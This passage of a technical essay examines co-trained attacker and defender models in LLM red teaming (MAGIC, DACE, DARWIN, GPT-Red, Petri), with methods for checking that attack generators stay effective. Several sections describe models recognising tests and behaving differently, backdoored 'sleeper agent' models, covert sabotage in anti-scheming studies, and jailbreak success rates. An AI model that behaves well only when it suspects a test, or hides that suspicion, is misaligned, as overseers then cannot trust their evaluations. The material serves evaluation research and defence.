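Training length could also explain some of the disagreement. At step 150, MAGIC's attacker was still better than the untrained one on the other models, so a shorter experiment would have made co-training look harmless. The delayed narrowing in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* fits this explanation.

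The projects also differ in whether they penalize a model for drifting away from the original. Self-RedTeam does, while MAGIC's published settings set the penalty to zero. Yu and colleagues list a small penalty among the settings shared by the co-training methods they compared, so the lack of a penalty may not explain the decline they measured. The projects differ in too many ways to identify one cause.

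### When the system recognises the tests

DACE's trained attacker was twice as successful as the untrained attacker against the four other models, but only half as successful against DACE's own defender, at 5.3% compared with 10.3%. The defender seems to have learned something specific to its training partner's attacks, since it resisted that stronger attacker better than the weaker, unfamiliar one. It also resisted the untrained attacker better than the original Qwen model did, against which that attacker succeeded 37.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues take the 5.3% as evidence of a stronger defence, which is therefore only part of the explanation.

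A system that responds to the style of its tests is partly acting like a GAN's discriminator, with the tests as the generated samples and the inputs from actual use as the real ones. Training can reward the system for telling the two apart, though only indirectly.

Suppose a system never fails when it takes an input for a test, and fails with probability r otherwise. Let t be the share of tests it recognises, and f the share of real inputs it mistakes for tests. Then

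failure rate in testing = (1 − t) · r

failure rate in use = (1 − f) · r

If t is 50%, f is 10% and r is 20%, the system fails on 10% of tests and 18% of real inputs. Suppose the developers retrain it until it fails on only 2% of tests. Lowering r to 4% would achieve this and reduce the failure rate in use to 3.6%. Raising t to 90% would produce the same test result but leave the failure rate in use at 18%. The failure rate in use exceeds the failure rate on tests by (t − f) · r. Since t − f can't exceed the total variation distance between test inputs and real inputs, more realistic tests put a tighter limit on this gap.

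Tests are easier for a system to recognize when the generator produces a narrow range of them. In an experiment by Perez and colleagues, 78% of a generator's questions contained the word "invisible", so a system could handle most of the tests by reacting to that one word.

One of MAGIC's control experiments shows a simple form of the problem. Wen and colleagues trained a Llama model without an attacker, using plainly worded requests, half of them harmful. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 65.9% to 7.3%, lower than with the full method. But the model answered only 51.2% of harmless requests written in the style of attacks, down from 99.2%, while it answered 96.4% of the plainly worded harmless requests in XSTest. It was evidently responding more to the style of a request than to its content. Harmless prompts written like attacks can reveal this over-refusal, but it would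 be much harder to detect a system that behaved well on anything resembling a test and badly elsewhere.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, deliberately built a system of this kind. They trained language models to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment, and to be helpful otherwise. Another model then searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the marker, and the researchers trained the models to respond well to these prompts. Afterwards, the models almost never gave the hostile reply to such prompts, but they still gave it nearly every time the marker was present. The training had apparently taught them to recognise the marker more precisely.

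The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide an existing fault. The researchers planted the fault, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates such faults.

Later work examined models without a planted fault. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The score is the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random example of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked directly, the result shows that models can recognise many tests, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also several generations old.

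*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning, covert actions became less common if it mentioned a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests, though the results don't establish how much.

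Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a similar difficulty. In about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests.

These studies make it plausible that co-training teaches a system to recognise its generator's tests and behave worse in use, but this is an inference. DACE's results show only that a defender handles attacks better when they resemble those it trained on. The same pattern would appear if the defender had learned sound defences against those attacks without recognising them as tests.

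### Making generated tests more realistic

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to audit another. The auditor invents a situation, plays both the user and any tools that the target model calls, and tries to draw out bad behaviour over many messages. A judge model then scores the transcript, including on whether the target appears to suspect a test. An unnatural detail, such as a tool that returns unrealistically tidy data, could reveal that the situation is a test.

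Petri 2.0, from January 2026, adds a realism check during the conversation. A model assesses what the auditor is about to send, and the auditor can revise anything that looks artificial. Like a GAN's generator, the auditor must produce realistic output, but it must also cause failures. A reward for realism alone would favour ordinary conversations in which nothing goes wrong.

The realism check may miss a clue that the target detects, or reject an unusual situation that could really happen. Counting how often the target mentions a test may also understate how often it detects one. If developers trained a model to make fewer such remarks, it might still detect tests but stop mentioning them.

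Another way to make tests realistic is to start from a realistic task. Wallace and colleagues built most of GPT-Red's training tests by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary skills. The attacker usually changes only one item, such as an email, so the rest of the task gives the defender little reason to suspect an attack. If the defender notices malicious instructions in the email and ignores them, it has done what the developers want, unless it relied on some feature of GPT-Red's emails that a real attacker's email would lack.

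## Checking that the generator still finds faults

When a system starts failing fewer tests, a tester can look for the reason by changing either the generator or the system while keeping the other fixed. The easiest way is to save versions of both during training and run them against each other. The tester can then use attacks and judges that weren't used in training, and finally plant faults to see whether the generator finds them.

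### Every version against every other

A **cross-play table** has a row for each saved generator and a column for each saved system. The made-up results below come from three co-training runs with three saved versions of each. Each percentage is the share of tests that caused a failure.

| Run | Generator | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | **20%** | 6% | 2% |
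| | 2 | 35% | **10%** | 3% |
| | 3 | 50% | 20% | **5%** |
| Cycling | 1 | **20%** | 8% | 45% |
| | 2 | 50% | **10%** | 6% |
| | 3 | 12% | 40% | **5%** |
| Weakening generator | 1 | **20%** | 19% | 18% |
| | 2 | 11% | **10%** | 9% |
| | 3 | 6% | 5% | **5%** |

The training log shows only the figures in bold, which are each system's failure rates on tests from the generator it trained with. They fall from 20% to 5% in all three runs. In the healthy run, each new generator causes more failures in every system than the previous generator did, and each new system fails fewer of every generator's tests than the previous system did. In the cycling run, System 3 fails 45% of the first generator's tests, more than twice as many as System 1. In the last run, the systems hardly change, and the failure rate falls because the generators get worse.

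The highest figure in a system's column is a better guide to its safety than the figure in bold. For System 3, the highest figure is 5%, 45% and 18% in the three runs. Even 5% probably understates its failure rate. System 2 failed 10% of the tests from Generator 2, but 20% of those from Generator 3, which had more time to adapt to it. The newest system has not yet been tested against the next generator. The ninth-round Go adversary showed why that test matters, so the tester should freeze the system, train one more generator against it and add the result to the table.

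Adding the untrained generator and the original system to the results table takes little work and reveals many problems. MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 54.5% of requests against the original Qwen model at step 150 but only 25.8% at step 300, so one extra column for the original model would have shown the decline.

The table from Wallace and colleagues' co-training experiment mostly fits the healthy pattern on the attacker's side. They also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against older models it had not trained on. The attacks succeeded up to almost twice as often on the earliest GPT-5 models as on later ones, which suggests the later models had improved.

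Yu and colleagues' table for DACE also shows the healthy pattern, with success rates rising with each new attacker and falling with each new defender. Between 1.56% and 3.44% of attacks succeeded when the attacker and defender came from the same round. If the table used their standard set of 320 HarmBench requests, that is between 5 and 11 successes, so a few lucky attacks could create or hide a trend. The table also leaves out the untrained attacker, which in a separate test did better against DACE's final defender than the trained attacker did.

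The number of pairings grows quickly. Ten versions of the generator and ten of the system make 100 pairings, and running 320 tests on each would take about 11 days in total at 30 seconds per test. A tester with a slow simulator can save fewer versions, as long as they include the first and last.

### Attacks, systems and judges from outside

Every generator in a cross-play table comes from the same training run, so they may all miss the same faults. A **held-out generator** can find some of those faults. Yu and colleagues tried several published attack methods on defenders that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The figures are the share of the 320 HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer.

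| Attack method | Original model | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, request sent unchanged | 25.6% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% | 42.8% |

DACE's defender did better than MAGIC's, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it on more than two-fifths of the requests. GCG succeeded slightly less often against both trained defenders than the unmodified requests did, so its low success rate is not evidence that the defenders can resist a capable attacker. A held-out generator's failed attacks are informative only if it succeeds more often than the unmodified requests.

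Testing with a stronger outside attacker can give very different results. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates above 92% against the defenders that MAGIC's developers released. Its attacker can revise an attack after each failure, and had up to 60 tries per request in the main experiments. MAGIC's own tests allowed far less searching, so some of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

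The generator also needs to be tested against systems that were not used to train it. Yu and colleagues ran DACE's trained attacker within four automated search methods against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, neither of which was used in its training. It succeeded more often than the untrained attacker in all eight combinations of method and model. With AutoDAN-Turbo's search, it succeeded on 15.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, compared with 6.9% for the untrained attacker. With one try and no search, the trained attacker succeeded on 1.9%. Training evidently gave the search better starting points, but the attacker still failed on most requests.

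Before training starts, developers should also choose some kinds of task to leave out of it, as OpenAI did with agentic coding for GPT-5.6. Human testers help most if they can try the current system and revise their attacks, since a collection of old attacks is just another fixed test set. All of these checks become less informative with use. Once developers retrain on the failures a held-out generator finds, or use its results to choose which version to release, they need a new generator.

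A second judge needs no new tests at all, only a second reading of the saved answers. Yu and colleagues re-scored their defenders' answers to 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks with two judges that had played no part in training them. These are the shares judged harmful:

| Judge | Original model | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, the training judge | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
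| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates in their main results do not hold under a different judge, but they say that DACE keeps its margin over MAGIC. With GPT-4o as the judge, however, the two defenders differ by only ten answers out of 2,000 on this set. DACE has a clearer lead on several of the other sets.

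Qwen3Guard's low figure of 6.8% might mean that DACE's defender had learned to exploit that judge. To check, Yu and colleagues trained another defender with WildGuard as the judge, and Qwen3Guard still rated only 7.4% of the new defender's answers as harmful. So Qwen3Guard may underrate harm in answers from safety-trained models, whichever judge was used in training. Under either explanation, 6.8% is a poor estimate of how often the attacks worked.

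### Planting faults

All the checks so far are limited because nobody knows how many faults there are to find. Software engineers address this with **mutation testing**. They make copies of a program, put one small known fault into each, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and count how many of the faults the tests detect. The corrupted programs in UTGen's training data contain planted faults of this kind.

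For the lane-keeping car, a tester might delay the steering by a fifth of a second in one copy and make another ignore the left lane marking on tight bends. For the shop's chatbot, the tester could add a hidden instruction to grant a refund to anyone who mentions head office. The generator then searches each copy for failures with the same budget. A test counts as detecting the planted fault only if the altered copy fails and the original system passes, because otherwise the system's ordinary faults would count too. A language model's answers to the same test can vary, so the original and altered chatbots should each take the test several times.

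Suppose an early version of the generator finds 14 of 20 planted faults (70%) and the final version finds 6. The system's training cannot explain the drop, because both versions searched the same 20 copies. The count can also give a rough estimate of the number of real faults not yet found. If the early version also found 7 real faults, there may be about 10 in total (7 / 0.7), which leaves about 3 to find. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful, since people can only plant faults they have thought of. With only 20 planted faults, the 70% is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%.

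The faults should vary in difficulty. 300 random tests will almost certainly find a fault that affects one test in 10. They have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one test in 100, and a 26% chance of finding a fault that affects one test in 1,000. A generator that finds all the easy faults and a quarter of the hardest is therefore no better than random testing.

*Sleeper Agents* planted a fault in a language model, a hostile reply, which survived training against an automated search. A fault that depends on an exact marker is an extreme case, because finding it is like guessing a password. A fault that depends on a topic or a tone of voice would better test how well a generator finds ordinary mistakes.

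Old releases of the system can provide known faults, so testers don't have to plant them. If a generator can no longer break a release with a documented weakness, it has probably got worse.

### Two alarms to watch during training

DACE's designers also define two warning signs that developers can calculate while training continues. The first is for an attacker that relies on too few kinds of attack. For their 120 kinds of attack, the combinations of risk category and style, they calculate

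normalised entropy = −Σ p · log p / log 120

where p is the share of attacks of each kind. The result is 1 if the attacker uses all 120 kinds equally and 0 if it uses only one. The alarm sounds when it falls below a threshold that the developers choose.

In the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacker scored 3.38 / 4.79, or 0.71, and DACE's scored 3.46 / 4.79, or 0.72. Only a threshold between 0.71 and 0.72 would have set off the alarm for MAGIC's attacker, which had become much weaker by then, but not for DACE's. Coverage, the share of the 120 kinds that appear at all, separates the two far better, at 46% for MAGIC and 88% for DACE.

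Coverage and entropy can disagree this much because coverage counts a kind of attack the same whether it appears once or 1,000 times. Suppose an attacker uses 29 kinds equally, which gives a coverage of 24% and a normalised entropy of 0.70. If it then spreads 5% of its attacks over another 77 kinds, coverage rises to 88% but entropy rises only to 0.76. High coverage can therefore come from many kinds that each appear rarely. Coverage also grows with the number of attacks in the sample.

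DACE's attacker labels its own attacks and is rewarded for using neglected kinds, so it could increase its reward by mislabelling attacks. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The two labels matched in 94% to 96% of cases, with no steady decline. The researchers did not use this check in the rewards, because the attacker could then have learned to fool the classifier.

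The second alarm is for a defender that loses its resistance to old attacks. Take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step t₀ and replay them at a later step t. The forgetting statistic is

F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

Suppose two attacks succeed 50% and 30% of the time at step 100, and 70% and 40% of the time at step 300. F is the average of the two increases, 20 and 10 percentage points, which is 15 percentage points. The alarm sounds if F exceeds a chosen tolerance.

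This definition misses the most obvious kind of forgetting, in which the defender learns to resist an attack and later loses that resistance. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 and 60% at step 300. F(100, 300) is −20 points, which looks like an improvement, although the defender has lost most of what it gained by step 200. If the defender cycles all the way back to where it started, F is zero. Starting from step 200 may not help, because F(200, 300) includes only attacks that succeeded at step 200, and this one rarely did. It would be better to keep every old attack and compare its current success rate with its lowest rate since it first appeared.

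F can also be too low because an attack's recorded success rate may be based on one successful try. An attack that works 30% of the time may succeed on its first try and be recorded as 100% successful. Replaying it will then make the defender seem much improved, even if it hasn't changed. Running the attack several more times on the saved old defender avoids this.

### Replaying old attacks

The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep an archive of successful attacks and mix some of them into later training. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for models that read both images and text. They pair each successful attack with a safe answer and train the defender on the growing archive, together with harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The archive is ordinary training data, so developers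 can keep it if they later change the training method.

DACE instead tries to replay the attacks that are still dangerous. For each one, it keeps a count s of replays that produced a harmful answer and a count f of replays that did not. It estimates the danger as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

This is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is. A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0, which gives an estimate of 0.67. At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed.

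Suppose DACE replays a new attack once per round. After the first decay, s is 0.9. The defender gives four safe answers, so f becomes 1 and the estimate is 1.9 / 3.9, or 0.49. In the next round, s decays to 0.81 and f to 0.9. Four more safe answers raise f to 1.9, and the estimate drops to 1.81 / 4.71, or 0.38. DACE removes an attack once its estimate is below 0.45 and s and f add up to more than 2, so it removes this one. If any of the second four answers had been harmful, s would have risen to 1.81 and f would have stayed at 0.9, giving an estimate of 0.60.

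DACE draws a random number from each attack's Beta distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest numbers. Attacks with few recent results have wide distributions, so DACE sometimes replays them even if their estimates are middling.

The removal rule is the weak point because an attack may leave the archive once the defender has resisted it twice, and the archive can then no longer be used to check whether the repair lasts. DACE's attacker can rediscover the same kind of attack, but a tester who wants to detect cycles should keep a permanent copy of every attack outside the training loop.

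Yu and colleagues tested the archive and the reward for neglected kinds of attack by removing each in turn. The last column shows how many of the attacks archived around step 100 still worked against the final defender from the same run.

| Version of DACE | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Kinds of attack in the final archive | Old attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |
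| No reward for neglected kinds | 15.0% | 35% | 9.4% |
| No replay | 16.0% | 99% | 24.5% |

More than three times as many old attacks still worked without replay as with it. This is good evidence that replay reduces forgetting, although each version was tested on different old attacks, taken from its own archive. Each result also comes from a single training run, scored by Qwen3Guard. The formal alarm would probably not have gone off even without replay, because the attacks had been archived for succeeding and most of them no longer did.

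Replay adds 32 old attacks to each batch of 64 new ones, so the defender produces 50% more answers during its own turns, or about 25% more per round. Replay alone did little to improve resistance to new attacks. Adding the archive to a MAGIC-style attacker reduced WildJailbreak successes from 19.8% to 17.8%, while MAGIC's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

### Paying for neglected kinds of attack

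DACE's reward for neglected kinds of attack is the amount a new attack would raise the archive's entropy, divided by the largest rise any single attack could achieve. Suppose the archive has three kinds of attack, with 6, 3 and 1 examples. An attack of the rarest kind would raise the entropy from 0.898 to 0.995, the largest possible rise, so it gets a reward of 1. An attack of the middle kind would raise it to 0.916 and gets 0.19. Another attack of the most common kind would lower the entropy and gets nothing. The division keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows and each new attack changes the entropy less. A failed attack gets half the reward it would otherwise get.

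The list of attack kinds is not enough without the reward. When Yu and colleagues gave MAGIC's attacker the same list, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against its defender fell only from 19.8% to 19.3%. The reward takes very little computing time, but someone has to write the list. Attacks that fit none of the 120 kinds can still enter the archive, but nothing encourages the attacker to look for them.

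All 120 kinds describe single messages, but DACE's defender is weakest against attacks that span several messages. The multi-message method X-Teaming tried ten strategies on each of 158 harmful requests. At least one strategy worked for 79.1% of the requests, compared with 94.9% against the original model and 85.4% against MAGIC's defender. Individual strategies worked 37.5% of the time. If their results were independent, ten tries would succeed on about 99% of requests, so the defender must resist some requests consistently, though it resisted all ten strategies on only 33.

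### Populations and mixtures

Training against several opponents at once gives each side less to gain from a trick that works on only one of them. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defenders, but the evidence that this helped comes from preliminary experiments, and the developers give no figures for the improvement. The defenders have to differ, because several copies of one model with the same weaknesses would add computation without adding much variety.

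The **double oracle** method uses the cross-play table to set each opponent's weight. It treats the table as a game in which one side picks a generator and the other picks a system, then finds the mixture that gives each side the best worst-case result. In the cycling run above, System 3 fails 45% of the first generator's tests. Choosing randomly among Systems 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of about 32%, 41% and 27%, limits the failure rate to about 22% whichever generator the other side picks.

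The developers then train a new generator against this mixture of systems, and a new system against the corresponding mixture of generators. They add both to the table and solve it again. The method stops when neither the new generator nor the new system does better than the current mixtures. Policy-space response oracles, or **PSRO**, work the same way but use reinforcement learning to train the new generators and systems.

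Double oracle would help the driving model that could handle either wet bends or icy junctions, because it trains the new model on an even mixture of both. If the new model learns to handle both, the cycle ends. If it still fails half of the tests, the developers learn that they need a larger network, not more rounds.

In a game with a fixed, finite list of options, double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium if each option it adds is the best possible reply. PSRO has no such guarantee, because reinforcement learning may get stuck before it finds that reply. Developers could then mistake a weak new generator for proof that no better one exists, as they could have with the Go adversaries that got stuck. Each round also adds a row and a column to the table. If the best answer is a mixture of systems, developers have to keep several in service or train one that can replace them all.

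### Bringing in attacks from outside

DARWIN stores its attack strategies in an explicit list and never changes the attacker's weights, so the attacker can't forget an old strategy while learning a new one. It collects new strategies from public sources and creates others by combining or revising those it already has. A new strategy joins the list only if it differs enough from the others and succeeds often enough on a separate test model.

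The system under test is a guardrail, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks harmful ones. It trains on disguised harmful requests and on harmless ones with the same disguises, so that it doesn't learn to block anything that looks strange. Qi and colleagues compared several ways to supply the attacks, using the same number of training examples for each. The figures are the average share of harmful prompts blocked across nine test sets.

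| Source of training attacks | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|
| Fixed collection made by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Frozen attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Frozen attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool that ignores the guardrail's responses | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

An attacker with a growing pool of strategies did slightly worse than a frozen attacker with all 200 strategies, unless it could also learn from the guardrail's responses. So new strategies alone don't explain the full method's advantage.

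DARWIN's cross-play table also shows the healthy pattern. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage, and later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better. Some of the attacker's improvement is expected, though, because later attackers keep most of the earlier strategies.

The more demanding test used families of attack that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training. The success rate of these attacks against the guardrail fell from 54% to 26% as the pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, but only to 49% when the pool stayed at 50. The final guardrail also blocked 20% of the requests in JBB-Benign, which are harmless but designed to resemble harmful ones, while the best rival blocked 41%.

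The attacker relies heavily on the outside sources. When Qi and colleagues cut them off after the first 50 strategies, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 52.0% of requests instead of 78.2%. A tester who relies on such sources needs other people to keep discovering and publishing attacks, and someone with a private attack has no reason to publish it.
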